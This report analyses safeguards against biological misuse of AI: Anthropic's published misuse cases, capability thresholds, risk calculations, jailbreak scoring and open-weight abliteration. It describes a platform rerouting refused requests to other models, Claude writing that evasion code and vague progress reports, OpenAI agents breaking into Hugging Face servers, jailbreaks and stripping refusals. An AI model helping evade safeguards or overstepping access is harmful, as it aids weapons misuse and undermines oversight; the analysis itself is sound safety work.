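Providers can only review the prompts and answers they store, and many business customers want zero data retention, meaning that the provider stores neither. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Mythos by default, although customers will be able to combine zero retention with automated monitoring once Anthropic's new system is available. Thirty days is enough to notice a burst of suspicious activity, but it may be too short to detect a research project that proceeds slowly over many months, unless the provider keeps suspicious material for longer.

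If a review finds misuse, the provider can ban the account, improve its filters, and alert the authorities or other companies. The rule a user has broken may have little to do with the danger. In two of its biological cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it offers no service. The researchers' location was much easier to establish than their intent, but a scientist doing the same work from a supported country would not have broken that rule.

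### Anthropic's five cases

The biological filter responded quite differently across the five cases of working scientists that Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Research | What Claude did | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Later gave editorial help with research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning and data analysis for weeks | Did not stop work on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
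| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of animal venoms | Helped build the catalogue and software to optimise toxins | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with the designs and wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Let most of it through |

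Anthropic takes the bird flu case as evidence that its safeguards work, because they pushed the researcher towards weaker models that gave mostly clerical help. That may be right, but the company does not report how often the researcher tried and failed to use a stronger model, so price or habit could also explain the choice of weaker models.

The chikungunya case is the most worrying for anyone relying on a single company's filter. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was planned for a military research institute. It found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Claude's refusals had annoyed the platform's customers, so its developers built a system that sent refused requests to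 a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and shared its findings with the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions directly to more permissive models, and its developers tested each new version to make sure questions Claude would refuse never reached it. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had described the task as fixing excessive refusals. A biological filter is unlikely to catch such a request, since it asks for ordinary programming.

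Anthropic's filter worked as designed, but the scientists could still get an answer from another provider. One company's refusal protects the public only to the extent that the next available model is less useful. If the two models are about equally capable, refusing does almost nothing to stop a user with this kind of platform. It does more against a lone novice who tries one chatbot and gives up. The refusal in this case also gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, and without that investigation, people outside the platform might not have known about the rerouting.

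Anthropic concludes from the cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). He would deny them to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing biological weapons.

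The cases support this only in part. A trusted access programme makes little difference if the public model already answers the question, as it did in the last three cases, so the provider also has to restrict the public model. The people involved were apparently genuine scientists, several backed by real institutions, so a credential check alone might well have approved them. To keep them out, a provider would have to judge their institution or government, which would also exclude a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

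### What outsiders cannot check

The National (2026) quotes one X user who complained that Anthropic says things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and many of the scientific details, because identifying the researchers could put them at risk and they may have done nothing wrong. Other specialists therefore cannot judge whether the research was unusually dangerous, whether Anthropic identified the institutions correctly, or whether Claude's help was as limited as the company believes. The authorities and AI companies that received the findings may be able to check some of this privately.

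Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it describes them as notable examples, not typical ones. They cannot show how common such use is or how much Anthropic missed, which the company may not know. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of vetted access it recommends. But the account includes embarrassing details that a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out, such as Claude's role in building the rerouting system and the operator's quick return.

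Some press coverage made the cases sound more alarming than Anthropic had. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reported for CNN that all of the roughly 35 research efforts involved "potentially concerning activity". That headline and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* both give the impression that the safeguards stopped the work. In three of the five cases, the filter let most or all of the work through, and Anthropic acted against the accounts only afterwards.

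## How could a measured risk level set the strength of safeguards?

Developers can make almost every safeguard stricter or looser, for example by changing the score at which a classifier triggers, how many users they vet or how long they keep records. Stricter settings stop more misuse but also block more legitimate biology work, so developers need a way to decide how strict to be. Most large developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said they will need stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind.

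The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which describe how likely and how severe harm would be. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model, whereas the likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people try and what stops them.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the corresponding safeguards, known as ASL-3, which combined real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, payments for reported jailbreaks, exemptions for vetted users and stronger security for the model's weights.

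Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 and concerns known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide such a project.

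Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing a leading specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

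OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has a similar policy but has published much less about its biological safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Google DeepMind's report for not even specifying that the company's classifiers block harmful answers.

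| Threshold | Definition | Evidence | Safeguards triggered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | Significant help for people with basic science backgrounds | Test tasks, planning trials, expert red-teaming | ASL-3 package | Applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, since replaced |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The same kind of help with known chemical or biological weapons | Tests and written arguments in regular Risk Reports | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | "Likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview |
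| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can replace a world-leading specialist in making a new weapon | As for CB-1 | ASL-3 strength for more kinds of request, plus advice to policymakers | Anthropic no longer says its models are well below the level of helping sophisticated users |
| OpenAI, High | Help for novices in creating biological or chemical threats | Capability tests and expert judgement | Safeguards before release | First applied to biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
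| OpenAI, Critical | A more severe level than High | As for High | Safeguards during development too | Raised in August 2026 for cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind | A capability that would pose severe risk without new safeguards | Mostly benchmarks in 2025 | Classifiers, with few published details | Has said its strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities |

The status of CB-1 comes from hugobowne, in *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment.

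Words such as "significantly" are vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether the model enables 0.01% of novices or all of them. Out of a million novices, that could mean 100 people or a million. A sensible developer would choose very different safeguards for those two cases, but both could count as High.

### When a company "cannot rule out" danger

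Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers told the company the model was qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protection. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, improved less and kept the older safeguards. The company said it might turn the new measures off if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

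"Cannot rule out" replaces a numerical cut-off with a burden of proof, because the developer must add safeguards unless it can show that the model falls below the threshold. This makes sense if tests take longer than the time available before release, or if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one mostly wastes scientists' time.

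But the rule only determines when to act. Once a company cannot rule out danger for any of its leading models, the rule applies to all of them and gives no reason to protect one more strongly than another. OpenAI has since used the phrase "cannot rule out" outside biology. In August 2026, citing test results and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

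Anthropic chose a qualitative standard rather than a number because, as it wrote in its 2025 safeguards report, the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". There are no known attacks to count, so nobody can calculate how often a model leads to one. Under its standard, Anthropic would identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way. It also decided to count only the harm that AI adds compared with the tools available in 2023.

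The 2026 policy has a more ambitious stated aim. Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy itself calls for an analysis of the risk left after safeguards but sets no numerical limit on that risk. To meet the industry-wide standard for CB-1, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what a good argument is, and says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

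### A worked calculation

A developer that wanted a number could start with the harm that its model adds:

Added successes = attempts × share that get usable help × rise in the chance of success

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to carry out a biological attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with its help. These numbers are invented for illustration. If every attempt got help, the model would add an average of 0.4 successes a year (100 × (0.5% − 0.1%)).

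Suppose also that the highest tolerable risk is 0.04 added successes a year, or one every 25 years. At most 10% of attempts may then get usable help (0.04 ÷ 0.4), so the safeguards have to stop the other 90%. If a stronger model raised the chance of success to 2.1%, it could add two successes a year instead of 0.4. That is five times as many, so the share of attempts that get help would have to be five times smaller, or 2%. A threshold can't scale safeguards with risk in this way, because it treats every model above it alike.

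The calculation assumes that help is all or nothing and benefits every attacker equally. But people who can get past a filter may also be more skilled, in which case the help they get is more dangerous than average. The calculation assumes that someone the safeguards stop gets no equivalent help elsewhere, which was false for the platform that sent refused questions to a competitor's model. It also assumes that all successful attacks are equally harmful.

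The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed matters most. Suppose the model's reputation encouraged another 100 people a year to try. Even if the safeguards kept the model from helping any of them, each would still have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, which adds 0.1 expected successes a year. That alone is more than twice the tolerance, and only measures outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, could reduce it.

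A developer would need to estimate the share of whole attempts that get usable help. This differs from a classifier's error rate because an attacker may need many answers or may keep rewording a request until it gets through. Most published filter tests count single requests.

### How uncertainty spreads the answer

The increase in success is the hardest of these quantities to measure. The Active Site laboratory trial and the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, both novice studies from February 2026, provide some real estimates to replace the invented ones. The computer study reports odds ratios, but odds and probabilities are almost equal when success is very rare, so we can apply both studies' figures to the invented 0.1% starting point.

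| Assumed effect of the model | Chance of success with help | Added successes if everyone gets help | Largest share that may get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, low end (0.74) | 0.07% | Below zero | No limit |
| Laboratory trial, best estimate (1.4) | 0.14% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Laboratory trial, high end (2.62) | 0.26% | 0.16 | 25% |
| Computer study, best estimate (4.16) | 0.41% | 0.31 | 13% |
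| Computer study, high end (6.87) | 0.68% | 0.58 | 7% |

With the same attempts and the same tolerance, the safeguards needed range from none to ones that stop 93% of attempts. Neither study measured an attack, and the laboratory figure applies to one task at a time. If a model made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of five tasks, and the effects were independent, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of about 5.4. Safeguards could then let through at most about 9% of attempts, instead of all of them.

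The number of attempts is also uncertain. If the true number were 1,000 rather than 100, the permitted share would be ten times lower, and if it were 10, the share would be ten times higher.

A developer can deal with this uncertainty by setting the limit from the model's expected effect, which gives the worse possibilities more influence than averaging the limits would. Suppose the two invented models from the first example are really one model, and it is equally likely to raise success by 0.4 or by 2 percentage points. The expected increase is 1.2 points, so the correct limit is about 3.3% of attempts. The limits for the two possibilities are 10% and 2%, which average 6%, but letting 6% of attempts through would add 0.072 successes a year, nearly double the tolerance.

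### Estimates of real risk

Researchers have published more detailed versions of this calculation. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would still be caught or stopped
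- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

Righetti then imagined AI systems that help produce satisfactory attack plans and raise by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many years, nearly all of which would have no attack.

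Part of the increase comes from extra attempts, because he assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would be twice as likely to try. Most of it comes from the much larger number of people who would be able to.

Righetti's 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI systems and 0.15% to 13% with them. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They broadly agreed with Righetti about the direction and size of the change, but all of them relied on judgement for quantities nobody has measured, such as how many people would try.

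His scenario has a practical advantage over "significantly help" because a trial could test it. The Active Site trial used easier tasks and found no increase in the share of novices who completed them. Its completion rates make an increase of 10 percentage points unlikely for mid-2025 models.

### Forecasts based on test results

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how specific AI test results would change their estimates of risk. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. When asked to suppose that AI matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert raised the estimate to 1.5%.

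Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

Someone who expects a test result in the 2030s may imagine it arriving with many other advances, and may raise their risk estimate because of those advances rather than the result itself. A result that comes early and alone is a weaker sign of danger, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk was 1.5%. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, conducted after o3's result, supports this reading, since the median forecast was still 0.3%. The participants were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

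The first study also estimated what safeguards could achieve, but in a different scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and if the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Combined, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk, but the 0.4% estimate doesn't show how much of that comes from safeguards on the model.

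The later survey comes closer to a scale for setting safeguards. It asked people to imagine repeating the Active Site trial with newer models, and to estimate the risk of an outbreak given different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if about 5% of the group with access to models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

Suppose a regulator would accept a risk increase of 0.1 percentage points, another invented figure. If 25% of novices succeeded, the risk would rise by 0.4 points, and safeguards would have to remove three-quarters of that. If half succeeded, safeguards would have to remove nine-tenths of the increase. A developer could publish a schedule like this before a trial and then follow it, which would make it harder to reinterpret an unfavorable result.

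However, the forecasts are a weak basis for such a schedule. Before the forecasters learned the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The results of this single well-run trial narrowed that range and lowered the median to 0.2%. The forecasters may also have assumed that some safeguards would already be in place, in which case the schedule would count part of the safeguards' effect twice.

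### From a calculation to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant.

The developer pays red-teamers to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then enters the result into a quantitative model that estimates how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter and how much harm the others could do. It keeps testing after release. If someone finds a much easier way past the safeguards, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to respond before the risk exceeds the agreed limit.

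The share of attempts that get help then depends on how much effort attackers will make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of attackers would persist for the 50 hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak. That share is within the 10% limit from the first example but above the 2% limit for the stronger model. If someone publishes the method, anyone can use it within minutes. Suppose a public jailbreak is available on one day in ten, the lowest specific figure in Anthropic's 2025 forecast, which also included "or less". If everyone gets help on those days, the average share would be 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%), which is above the 10% limit.

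This simple average could be too high or too low. A novice who needs months of help gets little from a single day, while an expert could wait for that day and get everything they need.

Anthropic's safeguards report has some features of a safety case. It considers seven ways an attacker could get sustained help, including finding a private jailbreak, buying one, abusing a vetted user's exemption and stealing the weights. It concludes that using a publicly known jailbreak is the most likely. Anthropic also lists the changes that would undermine its argument, such as the emergence of a black market in jailbreaks, and promises corrective action within 30 days of finding a significant change.

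The report is weakest on attackers who ask a series of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considers this unlikely to work because it designed its classifiers to prevent it, but that intention isn't evidence that the classifiers succeed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published "decent evidence" of robust safeguards in 2025, but that neither had provided a complete safety case.

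### Scoring a jailbreak

More serious jailbreaks increase risk more, and Anthropic already ranks jailbreaks by severity when it pays for them. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000, paying more for methods that worked on more questions and produced better answers. When deciding how fast to respond, the company also considers whether the method is public and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

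Answer quality matters because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, graders counted the important details in each answer. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks contained on average about 69% of the detail in an unprotected model's answers. On one question, they contained slightly more detail than the unprotected model's. Participants usually moved on once they reached the pass mark, so they might have got more detail if they had kept trying. The 69% figure is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks make answers much worse.

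A simple severity score could multiply the share of questions that a jailbreak works on by the share of detail it preserves. On an eight-question test, a method that works on every question with half the detail would score 0.5, and one that works on three questions with 90% of the detail would score about 0.34. But the second method could be more dangerous if those three questions cover the only steps the attacker can't manage alone. A useful score would also need to include how many people know the method and how long it keeps working, because a mediocre jailbreak on a popular website may help more attackers than an excellent one that one researcher reports privately.

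Developers have no common scale for matching safeguards to measured risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report both how easily people can get past their safeguards and how well the model performs when someone does. It also recommends that developers specify how safeguards should strengthen as uplift increases, even between two models on the same side of a threshold.

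GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would cover filters, access controls and monitoring together, and would show which kinds of attacker a product could withstand. Rating a product separately against each kind of attacker is sensible, because it could be strong against novices and weak against experts. A single composite grade could still hide a serious gap if the other results were good, as B3's letter grades did for models.

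### Why a score could mislead

If test scores decide when a company can release a model, the company has a reason to want low scores. It could train the model to do badly on a particular test, choose easier tests or stop testing too soon. SecureBio tries to prevent the most direct kinds of cheating. It adds distinctive strings of text to its tests so it can detect whether the tests have leaked into training data. For its private tests, it generally withholds the solutions, and it gives companies only summary results so they can't work on individual questions. Its contracts also forbid training on the tests.

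These rules don't prevent a company from describing a bad result in flattering terms. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, a reporting standard, in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, developers should explain what each chemical or biological test covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to examine the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out, which makes it hard to compare the companies. Ho and Berg suspect that companies withhold details only partly out of concern about helping attackers.

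Safeguards can lower a model's test score by making it refuse, so a developer might also wrongly conclude from a low score that the model needs weaker safeguards. For the calculation above, the developer should measure the increase in success with the safeguards off and the share of attempts that get help with them on. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes between tests of the underlying model, the system as configured, the safeguards, and the effect on human performance. A result for one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

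A good test of the safeguards doesn't cover places where the company forgot to install them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 11 months in exchanges between its models and contractors. The company disclosed this in August 2026 and downgraded a favourable judgement it had made in February. The users were contractors, not the general public, so the gap doesn't mean that 133 million dangerous exchanges took place. But a calculation based only on the public product would have missed the gap. For this reason, GovAI's report recommends assessing each way of using a model separately.

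Some people worry that numbers make guesses look like measurements. A limit of 10% sounds precise, yet the studies above could justify anything from 7% to no limit. But words can be too vague, since two people can agree that a model provides "significant" help while one imagines a hundred capable novices and the other a million. To calculate the risk, they at least have to state where they differ. The calculation is most useful when a developer publishes the whole range with its assumptions, rather than a single grade, and sets safeguards with the more dangerous part of the range in mind.

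Commercial pressure affects any system in which companies assess their own work. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer commits the company to meeting its industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

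This argument has some merit, as the platform that rerouted refused questions showed. But every company can make it about its competitors, and if they all do, none will strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic tries to discourage this by requiring both its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

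Critics doubt that such rules will hold. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including its very strict biological filtering. The filter is evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost, but the company could relax it at any time, and in August did so for most everyday biology.

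### Who checks the scores

SecureBio does much of the outside testing in biology. In February 2026, it announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). It already had a similar contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs its own tests, including the laboratory work with novices.

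Few organisations are involved. FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT agent for weaknesses, leads the European project's consortium. Its members include GovAI and Nemesys Insights, one of the firms behind B3. SecureBio also advised Anthropic on how an attack might happen. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have the necessary expertise, but the same specialists may help define a danger, write the test for it and judge the result. A mistaken assumption could then go unquestioned at all three stages.

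Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, but a biological finding doesn't automatically trigger a review. Under the July policy, a full external review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Zvi reports that METR questioned the method of a recent Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August deals at length with models that might act against their developers' wishes, so a reviewer who generally agrees with its conclusions doesn't necessarily endorse its biological estimates.

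The law now requires some of this work. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices match both.

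Neither law sets a maximum level of biological risk or specifies how strong a filter must be. Companies choose their own thresholds, and the laws mainly require them to explain and keep their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A vague commitment is easier to keep than a precise one, so legal enforcement gives companies a reason to avoid committing to numbers. A developer can also weaken its framework, but in California it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

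## Can safeguards survive when the weights are public?

Developers can tighten a filter, vet users or keep records longer only while the model runs on servers they control. If they publish the weights, the people who download the model decide whether to use those safeguards, however high its risk score. The only protection that comes with the download is what the developers built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

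### What a download leaves behind

Anthropic's cases of working scientists show how much safeguards depend on who hosts the model. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could investigate and ban the accounts because the request had passed through its servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes Anthropic's discoveries partly to Claude being a closed system. If the same scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer could not have blocked the request, read their history or closed their accounts.

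Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can add its own filters and logs. But a blocked user can switch to another host or download the model, so these safeguards mainly stop people who don't look for an alternative.

Publication is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model. They can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Anthropic's forecast that public jailbreaks of its hosted models would rarely be available depended on the company fixing each one quickly. A published method for bypassing an open-weight model's safeguards keeps working on every existing copy. Developers therefore have to build safeguards that will withstand methods invented after release.

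Open weights also have benefits. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, told RAND that these models support open research and let organisations run their own systems without relying on another company. They can also help with security. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because leading closed models had mistaken its work for an attack and refused to help. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, but whether to release them is a separate question from whether their safeguards survive release.

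### How easily refusals come off

Refusal training stays in a downloaded model because it changes the weights. It can work well against people who only write prompts. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, gave extra safety training to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The share of harmful prompts that got through their whole system fell from 59.7% to 3.0%. But their simulated attacker could only rewrite prompts, and a real attacker with the weights can also alter the model.

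Guerra's team at RAND evaluated a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra considers the whole process to be within reach of "many capable actors", which is a narrower claim than saying anyone could do it. She doesn't name the models or say how much the work cost, so her results support a general conclusion about open weights better than a comparison between particular models.

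People who lack the skill to modify a model can download one that someone else has already modified. A modification that cancels a model's learned tendency to refuse is usually called "abliteration." According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliterating a model used to take a senior data scientist, but it can now be done with a cheap laptop and free software.

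The clearest measurement of the effect comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In October 2026 it reported how more than 130 models each responded to hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. The non-profit scores each model out of 100 on how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the most serious subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties.

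CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones with their safeguards in place, but every abliterated model (one modified to stop it refusing requests) failed. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the model that Meng and Zhang used, fell from 97 to around 3 after abliteration.

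That drop shows how completely a modification can remove refusals, but it doesn't measure how much danger this creates. The testers checked whether a model supplied the requested information, not whether anyone could use it to carry out an attack. The benchmark covers terrorism in general, so much of it is unrelated to biology. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so it may well answer hard biological questions poorly. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

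Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face adds that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals also prevent useful work, such as the investigation of the attack on his company. But his point concerns how people use a modified model and doesn't cast doubt on the finding that the safeguard is gone.

The risk a stripped model adds depends on its capabilities. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap between the safeguarded and stripped versions of a model grew with size, because larger models had more dangerous capabilities to expose. Tech Against Terrorism reports that some abliterated models are now only months behind the frontier, and that stripped versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release. If so, the best of them are probably at least as capable as the mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial. Participants in that trial used models without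 safety classifiers, so its uplift estimates are a reasonable guide to how much a downloaded model could help a novice.

Readers of a safety score therefore need to know whether it would still hold after someone modified the model. A high refusal rate on BioTIER is useful evidence about a hosted model, because most users can't alter it, but for an open-weight model the rate applies only when users leave the safeguards in place. SecureBio, which runs BioTIER, found the strongest guardrails in a handful of very capable closed models and warns that those guardrails offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are also available.

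*Guardrails Under Test* (CTC at West Point, 2026), an article on an earlier pilot of the same terrorism benchmark, concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model. Nobody has tried this on every model, but a developer who releases weights should assume that some users will have a version that never refuses.

### Reducing what there is to expose

The first example in the earlier worked calculation shows what this assumption requires. In that example, there were 100 attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the tolerance was 0.04 added successes a year.

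Suppose the developer publishes the weights and half of the attackers use a copy with the safeguards removed. The model then adds 0.2 successes a year (50 × 0.4%), five times the tolerance of 0.04. The developer can't reduce the share of attackers who get help, so it has to reduce how much the model helps each one. To meet the tolerance, the increase in each attacker's chance of success must fall from 0.4 to 0.08 percentage points. These numbers are still invented, but they illustrate why research on open-weight safeguards concentrates on limiting what the model knows and making it harder to teach it more.

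The most direct approach is data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training. If someone later strips the model's refusals, it will answer, but it has learned little about the dangerous subject. It may even give wrong answers that sound right, and the Active Site participants lost time to advice like that.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to compare those whose training data included the hazardous text with those whose data did not.

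Their filter works in stages because carefully examining every document in a huge collection would take a lot of computation. A quick search first flags documents containing suspicious terms. A classifier then assesses whether each flagged document is hazardous, which keeps some harmless ones from being removed just because they share vocabulary with dangerous ones. The researchers tested the finished models on proxy knowledge, meaning biology related to weapons work but safer to ask about. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

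The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, and at each step the model read a batch of text and adjusted its weights slightly. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and did more than ten times better than existing methods that developers apply after training.

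Overcoming this barrier takes little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one high-end AI chip could finish in roughly nine hours. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need 100 times as much computing, which a well-funded group could still afford.

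The text is harder to get. Three hundred million tokens is about 2,000 long books, all on a narrow and partly restricted subject. A novice would struggle to assemble such a collection or judge its quality. A state programme might already have one, but it would also have scientists who already knew the material.

People can also get around the filter without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Filtering removes facts from the model's memory but not its general ability to read and reason about a scientific document. If the missing information is easy to find online, a filtered model with web access may be nearly as helpful as an unfiltered one.

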